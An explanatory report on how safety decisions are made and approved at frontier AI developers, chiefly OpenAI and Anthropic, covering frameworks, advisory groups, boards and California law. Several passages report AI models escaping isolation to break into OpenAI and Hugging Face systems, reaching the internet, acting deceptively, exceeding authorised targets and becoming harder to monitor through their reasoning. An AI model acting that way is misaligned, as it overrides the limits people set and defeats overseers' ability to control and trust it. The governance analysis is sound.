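# Who decides on safety in frontier AI development: companies, advisers, committees and government appointees

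## What safety decisions does a frontier developer face, and what kinds of power bear on them?

Frontier developers are companies that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI are among the best known. Their models write software, answer scientific questions and work through long tasks with little supervision. The same abilities could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid, so a developer has to decide several times for each model how much risk to accept. Executives make most of these decisions. Advisory groups, directors, trustees, outside testers, regulators and elected politicians are also involved, though some only read a report.

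*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and it reserves the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a single incident in which a model contributes materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

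### What a safety framework contains

A developer sets out its approach to such risks in a safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities call for which protections and who approves them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. Most frameworks centre on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, and the company commits to stronger protections once a model reaches one. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for example, if it can give meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known biological threat. It reaches the "Critical" threshold if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. The protections mainly secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy) and limit what users can get the model to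 do.

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, compared twelve developers' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve contained protections for deployment, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates. Nine had capability thresholds, and nine had conditions for halting a release. Eight had conditions for halting development; the policies of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI had none.

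### The decisions, from planning to retirement

A developer faces seven recurring safety decisions: where to set the thresholds, whether to start or continue training, whether staff may use the model, whether to release it and to whom, whether to pause or withdraw it, whether to disclose an incident, and whether to change the framework.

Developers set thresholds before training, and if a threshold is too high, every later protection arrives late. Each threshold depends on a judgement about how much risk is tolerable. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that regulators should in principle make that judgement, as they do in aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration sets the limit at less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The researchers found no AI developer that had stated its own tolerance in comparable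 terms. Companies set it implicitly through the protections they choose.

The decision to train a model got little formal attention at first, but that has changed. In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that approved releases above a certain level of capability, but OpenAI (2023) told the UK's AI safety summit that the board did not deal with whether to train a model. In August 2026, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and that its largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI cited an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It wrote "we" throughout and did not say which person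 or committee had made the decision. A month later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this kind.

Internal deployment, the use of a model by the company's own staff, often begins well before release, when few outsiders know what the model can do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways that none of the existing evaluations had captured. The company paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. California now requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

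Before a model is released, someone must decide whether to accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with protections in place. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* rules out deployment if that risk exceeds acceptable levels, and commits the company to recording why it considers the risk acceptable and what could overturn that reasoning. Test results inform the decision but do not settle it, and OpenAI calls the finding that a model has crossed a threshold a "holistic judgment". A model that crosses a threshold can still be released. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first of its models to meet the Critical threshold, and described the stronger safeguards with which it would release the model. The release decision also covers who can use the model, since a company can offer it to everyone, to selected organisations or to nobody.

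A company can easily pause or withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but doing so is close to impossible once the weights are free to download. Employees well below board level make some decisions to pause. Under the monitoring rules that OpenAI announced in August 2026, an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary goes to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The planned withdrawal of an old model is called retirement.

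A developer's own staff are the first to judge whether an event is a "critical safety incident", which California requires developers to report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the events in that category involve actual harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

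Finally, a company can amend the framework, which changes the terms of all the other decisions. This happens often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, four of them from February to May 2026. California requires a large developer to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but nobody outside the company has to approve it. At OpenAI, several senior staff may propose changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Material changes go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board "for oversight", wording that does not give it a veto.

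### Six kinds of power

People often describe a body as "overseeing" safety, which could mean almost anything. Six distinct powers bear on the decisions above.

- To recommend is to give advice that someone else may ignore. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a team of internal safety leaders, judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership then takes the final decision.
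- To decide is to give the approval without which a training run or release does not go ahead.
- To reverse is to stop or undo another person's decision. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* gave the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) as an example: it could delay a release until the company had resolved safety concerns.
- To inspect is to see models, records or staff at first hand. In November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) whose assessors would work on its premises.
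- To make binding rules is to impose duties that a company cannot decline, as a legislature does.
- To appoint is to choose the people who hold the other powers. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects a majority of that company's directors.

A hypothetical case shows how much these powers can differ. Halden, a developer, plans to release a model on a Thursday. On Monday, an outside evaluator reports to Halden that the model can guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus. The company's advisory group recommends a month's delay, but the chief executive thinks the finding is overblown and keeps to Thursday. A board committee could stop the release, but her memo reaches it on Friday, after the release. The trustees who elect the directors can choose new ones in the spring, and the state legislature can pass a law next year. The model is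 released on schedule even though everyone except the chief executive might have preferred to wait.

The committee in this story has all the authority it needs but gets the news a day late. If the evaluator had reported to it directly, the committee might well have stopped the release. Campos and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, in which one named person is responsible for each risk, the board oversees senior managers' decisions about it, and an independent audit function can challenge them.

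### Boards and public benefit corporations

OpenAI's and Anthropic's operating companies are both Delaware corporations. Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a board of directors manages the company or directs those who do, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. A charter can thus place some of the board's powers elsewhere. In practice, a board appoints the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and leaves the rest to management. Directors owe the company and its stockholders duties of loyalty and care, and the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* describes the state's approach as deference to directors who meet those duties. A court is therefore unlikely to second-guess an honest and careful decision to release a model.

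Both companies are also public benefit corporations. The Delaware Code requires directors of these for-profit companies to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in its charter. Directors of a conventional corporation may consider other people's interests only so far as this serves the stockholders financially, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). Directors of a public benefit corporation may thus turn down profit for the sake of safety. But under the same section of the Code, these provisions create no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit, so a member of the public who thinks the balance wrong gains no claim against the directors. A company can also give up this status,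 and since 2020 it has no longer needed a supermajority of stockholders to convert into a public benefit corporation or out of one, as Cooley notes.

### Statutes, executive orders and voluntary agreements

A statute binds companies until a legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down, and it usually carries a penalty. Under Senate Bill 53, only California's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company with revenue above $500 million. Violations include a large developer's failure to comply with its own framework, though the developer chooses what to promise in it. The statute does not apply where federal law preempts it.

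An executive order is a directive from the US president to federal agencies. The president can issue one without a vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it the same way. It affects companies mainly through powers Congress has already given the agencies.

The only penalty for breaking a voluntary agreement is embarrassment. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had still not published one. Four of the six, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, had promised a framework by February 2025.

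### From voluntary commitments to legal duties

Published frameworks grew out of promises of this kind. In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained commitments from seven companies to test their models before release and report the results. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) noted that the text did not specify who would hold the companies to account, and the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) presented the commitments as a first step that would last until regulation covered the same issues. METR proposed safety frameworks that year. Anthropic published its first version in September, and OpenAI (2023) published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December. The Seoul promises spread the practice. California's legislature then passed a strict bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom signed its milder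 successor, Senate Bill 53, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The European Union added its own duties through its AI Act and an accompanying code of practice. OpenAI responded in 2026 with a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as its framework under California law, and kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond legal requirements. If that division holds up, California's penalty for breaking one's own framework may not apply to promises made only in the Preparedness Framework.

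### The main bodies and the six powers

A dash means the body has little or no formal power of that kind. CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models.

| Body | Recommend | Decide | Reverse | Inspect | Make binding rules | Appoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company executives | To the board | Most matters | Their own and their staff's decisions | Yes | Inside the company | Staff and internal advisers |
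| OpenAI's SAG | Yes | Approves threat models (accounts of how harm could occur) | — | Evidence on models | — | — |
| Board of directors | — | Largest matters | Executives' decisions | Yes | Inside the company | Chief executive |
| OpenAI Foundation's SSC | Yes | — | Can delay a release | Yes | — | — |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | — | — | — | — | — | Majority of Anthropic's directors |
| Embedded assessors | Through their findings | — | — | On terms agreed with the company | — | — |
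| CAISI | Yes | — | — | By agreement with companies | — | — |
| US president | — | — | Earlier executive orders | — | For federal agencies | Heads of federal agencies |
| California and EU lawmakers | — | — | — | — | Yes | — |
| California's Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services | — | — | — | Reports from companies and their employees | Mainly enforcement, through the courts | — |

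## Who at OpenAI decides whether a model is trained further or released?

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the chief executive (Sam Altman, as of September 2026) or someone the chief executive designates makes "all final decisions", including whether to release a model and whether to accept any residual risk. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes recommendations, and the board can reverse a decision. The rules for training are newer and less settled. In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines that allow any one of several senior people to veto a training run. By then it had paused training twice that summer and autumn, and had released Astra, its first model to reach the Critical threshold.

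### From test results to a final decision

The Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. It is meant to prevent severe harm, by which OpenAI means an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. California's threshold for catastrophic risk is far lower, so an incident could be catastrophic under state law and still fall well short of the framework's threshold. OpenAI handles smaller harms through its other safety work.

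The process covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also covers major changes to an existing model, such as publishing its weights, and staff-only systems that can act on their own and substantially extend what AI can do. When it is unclear whether the process applies, the SAG decides.

Staff begin with automated tests, and for each one they set in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold. To find out what a determined attacker could get out of the model, they test a version that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best supporting software available. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

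The results go to the SAG in a Capabilities Report. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which may involve human experts, laboratory studies or an outside evaluator. It considers the quality of the tests as well as the scores.

Each area has two thresholds: High, for models that significantly increase an existing danger, and Critical, for models that create a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for example, it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish. It is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. In AI self-improvement, High means the equivalent of giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, and Critical means fully automated AI research. One sign of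 Critical capability would be a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI must have protections against misuse in place before releasing it. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must also have protections in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

A second document, the Safeguards Report, sets out how severe harm could come about, which protections address each route, how well they work and how much risk remains. It must cover harm from malicious users and from a misaligned model, one that causes harm of its own accord. OpenAI might argue that the model reliably refuses to help malicious users, that monitoring would catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For a misaligned model, it might argue that the model cannot carry out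 long tasks alone, or that it has no way to reach outside systems.

The SAG then has three options. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the protections insufficient and propose stronger ones or different conditions for release. It does not have the option of a flat refusal. Under the framework, the group should also keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, which encourages it to add conditions. The recommendation goes to the chief executive or the delegate, who decides.

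### How independent is the SAG?

The same chief executive or delegate appoints the SAG's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership may renew. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, and OpenAI expects the post to rotate. Under Appendix B of the framework, leadership can also decide without the SAG, so the group cannot "filibuster".

There is a reasonable case for this arrangement, because one person answers for the outcome and a slow or divided committee cannot hold up either a release or an urgent safety measure. But the SAG depends on the chief executive, whom it advises. A member who repeatedly objects to releases may not get another term, and the framework does not require the chief executive to explain why. The SAG also reviews proposed changes to the framework, and leadership decides on those too.

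OpenAI commits to documenting the SAG's decisions and reasoning. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. For major releases, the company publishes its test results and its reasons for going ahead, but the framework does not require it to publish the SAG's recommendation. The system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, may therefore not show whether the chief executive followed the group's advice.

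### What if a rival releases a dangerous model?

The framework lets OpenAI adjust its required safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to show that they are.

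If OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 of every 100 attempts to get help with a dangerous virus, and a rival then releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only 40, most attackers will turn to the rival. OpenAI's extra strictness will then mainly inconvenience honest biologists, so relaxing the safeguards might add little risk.

OpenAI could drop to 60 and still be more protective than the rival. If every developer had a similar clause, the least careful one would set the baseline for all the others. The condition about overall risk should limit how far protections fall, since an attacker who fails with one model can try the next. But OpenAI assesses that risk itself, through the same chain of advisers and executives.

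A rival's conduct can also influence a release without OpenAI invoking this clause. When the SAG judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it normally considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models. The framework requires OpenAI to acknowledge publicly when it lowers its required safeguards, but not when the SAG takes a rival's model into account in this way.

### Is there a version later than April 2025?

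Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework is dated April 15, 2025, and OpenAI was still using it in the summer of 2026. In May, when OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework for legal purposes, it described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach. On August 18 it announced a rewrite. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company thought the document, most of which it dated to December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) also reported that a new version was in preparation.

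Astra appears to have gone through the process under version 2 of OpenAI's framework. On September 1, the post in which OpenAI classified Astra as Critical still linked to the April 2025 announcement of that version, and four weeks later OpenAI was working on a framework to codify its newer practices for training. Version 2 was least complete for Critical models. It describes security controls and other safeguards for High models in detail, but for Critical models it requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

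### Did OpenAI disband its preparedness team?

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts that earlier in the summer, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models had escaped the controls meant to isolate them and broken into parts of the company's own research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. No monitoring was running on the model that escaped. Constantin reported that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki attributed this to the company underestimating what the model could do. Someone had therefore made an important safety judgement long before release. The Preparedness Framework covers such a decision only if OpenAI's own forecasts lead the company to put an unfinished model through the process.

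In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the incident. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, a summary of the report for The Next Web, Constantin (2026) wrote that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biology and cybersecurity, and that OpenAI called the change streamlining before a stock market listing. Nobody appeared to have lost a job.

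OpenAI disputed the Financial Times report on August 18. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin added this reply to the article.

Constantin and OpenAI agree that senior staff now divide the work by subject, but disagree about whether those staff still form a team. Constantin argued in the original article that no single team now had the whole picture, while OpenAI replied that Jain brings the subjects together. Either way, the formal right to decide did not move, since Appendix B gives the preparedness team no part in the decision. The change could still affect the evidence, because specialists in separate teams may be slower to notice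 if a model's skill at hacking makes its biological risks harder to contain.

### Astra, from the first warning to release

By early August, OpenAI could not rule out from its tests that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and it paused some internal work on the model, according to iClarified's *OpenAI's Astra Model Hits 'Critical' Cybersecurity Threshold, Prompting Safety Pause* (2026). Muncaster's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (2026) reported on August 11 that the company had also tightened its restrictions on testing. These steps were consistent with the framework, which calls for additional safeguards even when OpenAI only forecasts that a model will become Critical.

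A week later, OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause in reinforcement learning and the hold on its largest run. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was also moving resources into safety. The new monitoring became compulsory for reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Constantin reported that the monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it covered and had applied since August 7 whenever Astra used tools.

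Explaining the measures to reporters, Pachocki said it was urgent to prepare for similar developments outside OpenAI. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, said the requirements for safe development varied with the level of risk, as eWeek reported. It is unclear from these remarks, or from OpenAI's own post, who ordered the pause. Under Version 2, leadership makes "all final decisions", so authority over the pause would lie with the chief executive or a delegate.

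In tests led by experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a web browser and an operating system's core and built working attacks on them, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). OpenAI announced the model's Critical classification on September 1 with the words "We now believe", which do not identify who made the finding. If OpenAI followed its framework, the SAG determined that Astra had crossed the threshold, and the chief executive or a delegate then decided on release.

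OpenAI could argue that it had met the condition in its rule on halting development. Its framework had not specified the safeguards required for Critical capabilities, but the company set them out in the same post that announced the first model to need them. The rule requires only that OpenAI specify such safeguards, and it names no outside body to judge whether they are good enough.

The system card is dated September 3. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a rollout to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users and API customers to follow within days. Two days earlier, Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, had reported that only a limited group of testers would get Astra's full cyber abilities. The framework allows a Safeguards Report to include trusted-access arguments of this kind.

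Whoever approved the release had mixed evidence. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so 48 per cent of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also has separate sections on alignment tests contributed by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a nonprofit evaluator.

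But InfoQ reported that the system card also recorded a substantial decline in chain-of-thought monitorability, the ability to detect bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had presented expanded monitoring of that reasoning as one of its main responses to the Hugging Face incident. It then released a model that was harder to monitor in this way. Under Appendix B, the chief executive or a delegate had to accept that residual risk.

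### Vetoes over training runs

A second pause followed soon after the release. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. About nine days into the pause, the Chinese technology site IT之家 covered its announcement in *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), attributing the decision to the company and naming no individual.

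OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases at almost the same time. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead, and the aviation and nuclear power industries already use them. OpenAI called safety cases for AI "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those industries' safety cases, because each new level of capability brings new behaviour. The documentation it wanted before each training run could fall short of that ideal.

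*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of the procedure. The team behind a training run explains how it will train the model to behave well and how it will contain and monitor it. A colleague then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and giving an independent view of the risk, and the team has to respond. The case next goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a research vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run.

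Giving a head of safety a veto is a real change from the Preparedness Framework, under which the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can advise against a release but be overruled. A head of safety with a veto can stop a run even if everyone else wants it. Mistakes are also more likely to be on the side of caution, because one cautious reviewer is enough to stop the run.

One weakness is that the reviewers are all company executives. The research leaders responsible for a run must also answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI wants this to count in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to be careful, but it also means that one of the reviewers may be responsible for getting the run finished. The guidelines, as 卜 and IT之家 describe them, do not settle whether the chief executive could override a veto. Under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive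 makes final decisions, so a lasting veto would need a clear exception.

Some other provisions depend less on executives' judgement. A run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines a safety case, OpenAI should have a plan ready to pause every affected run immediately. Records of what the models did must be tamper-proof. The board's Safety and Security Committee should be able to see the safety cases, and auditors should have enough access to check them. After a serious incident, OpenAI should publish its findings and tell any affected outsiders as soon as possible. It should also be able to trace where it used a misaligned model's output, for instance to generate training data or grade other models, so it can undo the effects.

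OpenAI was still putting these recommendations into practice in late September and expected to revise them over the following weeks, so they are best read as the company's goals. The vetoes did not apply to the August pause or the release of Astra, both of which came before the guidelines.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the reviews between stages

On September 28, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Jain said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

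Jain is the only executive linked to this decision by name in that account. She gave the reason for it, but that does not establish that she made it. The head of safety may have decided alone, the SAG may have recommended it, or the chief executive may have agreed after hearing from both.

The grounds are also unusual for OpenAI's process, because deception is not one of the framework's three tracked areas and so no capability threshold would have forced the company to act. A tendency to deceive can still matter in a Safeguards Report, which has to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm, but Jain referred to company standards in general. The decision shows that OpenAI will hold back a finished model for its behaviour as well as its abilities, at some commercial cost. The delay to the Astra line was short. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covered a smaller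 release, GPT-6.1 Terra, on October 26. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17 with OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

The next day, OpenAI described a three-stage process of research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to OpenAI, a model now needs one review before staff can use it and another before its public release. The emphasis during research is on keeping the model in isolated environments, during internal deployment on testing its alignment and monitoring it closely, and at release on protecting against large-scale misuse.

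The review before staff use fills a gap in Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, which concentrates on the decision to release. The framework applies to systems used internally only if they are a substantial advance and can act on their own. The Hugging Face incident and the breach that led to the September pause both happened during internal testing, so a check before release would have come too late to prevent either.

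Even the new review would not have caught them, because both models were still at the research stage. At that stage, OpenAI now relies mainly on containment. It trains frontier models without a live internet connection, and the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Staff can also order a halt, and the system is designed to cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds.

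## Who makes the same decision at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI?

Almost everyone who can approve a model's release works for the company that built it. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. Anthropic gives it to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer. Google DeepMind has relied on internal councils. Microsoft leaves the decision to unnamed executive officers, and Meta leaves it to a "leadership team". xAI's framework of August 2025 doesn't name anyone who approves a release.

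### Two signatures at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) bases the main decisions on Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. Each report describes the harm Anthropic's models could do, the protections in place and the remaining risk, and must explain why the benefits justify that risk. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2.

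Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and draft the report. They ask colleagues to look for weak methods and missing evidence, and usually consult trusted outsiders too. Anthropic has no equivalent of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which has a formal duty to recommend a course of action. The draft and the feedback go to Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or release plans that follow from it. They must then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Directors and trustees therefore see the staff's objections, but normally only after the decision has been made.

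The Responsible Scaling Officer is "a designated member of staff" who puts the policy into practice. The officer approves relevant training and release decisions, checks major contracts against the policy, receives reports of violations and settles questions of interpretation. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over the post in October 2024 from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder. The policy does not specify who appoints or removes the officer, or what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. The most natural reading is that both must approve, which would give the officer a veto, but an officer who is also a senior executive has reasons to want a model to succeed.

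The two can approve a report alone except when "marginal risk analysis", the argument that a model adds little to the danger from rivals' models, plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Both the board and the Trust must then explicitly approve the report. Anthropic's rule is stricter here than OpenAI's, which lets the company relax its safeguards on somewhat similar grounds without the board's approval. The rule's weak point is that the people who draft and sign the report will usually be the first to judge whether the argument played a "major" role.

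Risk Reports appear only a few times a year, so many releases fall between them. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, it must publish a separate analysis. For a model that only staff use, it has 30 days to publish after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Risk Reports must also discuss whether past decisions to deploy such models internally still appear reasonable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on the review before internal deployment, and another on how Claude, the company's own model, reviewed the risk assessment.

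### Why did Anthropic drop its promise to pause?

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, set the protections required at each level of model capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Version 2.0 kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed this unilateral commitment.

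Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite of its policy as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The policy now separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic argues that the danger to the public depends on what every developer does. If a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had stopped. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

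The argument is strongest if rivals would carry on regardless. Three companies might each be six months away from a model that can design a new pathogen. If one pauses for a year and the others ignore it, the dangerous model arrives on schedule from a company with weaker protections. But if the pause persuades the others to wait, everybody gains time. A binding promise to pause might help persuade them, because they would know in advance that the company meant to keep it. Anthropic gave up some of that influence to stay free to continue development.

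It kept two conditional promises to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, the company will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
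- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make strong arguments of that kind, it will delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good.

Anthropic worries most about a situation between those two, a close race in which at least one rival is careless. The policy does not require a delay in that case. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, since a company can seldom be sure what its competitors will finish in the coming months.

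The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the February change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new document's basic design principle is flexibility. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, answered such objections in advance. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had expressly warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that readers could easily have got the impression that the company was making commitments it could not later drop.

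Karnofsky is right about the text, but that does not fully answer Mowshowitz. People who took a job or supported a law because of the promise may have given more weight to the headline than to the amendment clause. The episode also shows that it matters who can amend a framework. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, so the executives cannot rewrite the policy alone.

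### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Under its policy, a model meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. A "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, probably because AI is doing the research, also meets it.

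Acceleration counts as dramatic if Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the normal rate. Anthropic measures the normal rate in two ways, by the progress it would expect without significant help from AI and by the fastest progress it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. For example, if computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. A company moving at double speed would make two years of ninefold gains in one year, or about 81-fold. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, rather than more staff or chips, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

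Anthropic had narrowed this definition in July. Steady or slowing progress no longer counts, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI. The company reasoned that other obstacles might keep cancelling out the help from AI, in which case there would be no runaway acceleration to worry about.

Anthropic disclosed the finding in the prospectus for its stock market listing. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the relevant passage. On October 26 the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. The November 10 version reported "a determination" that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had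 observed from current ones.

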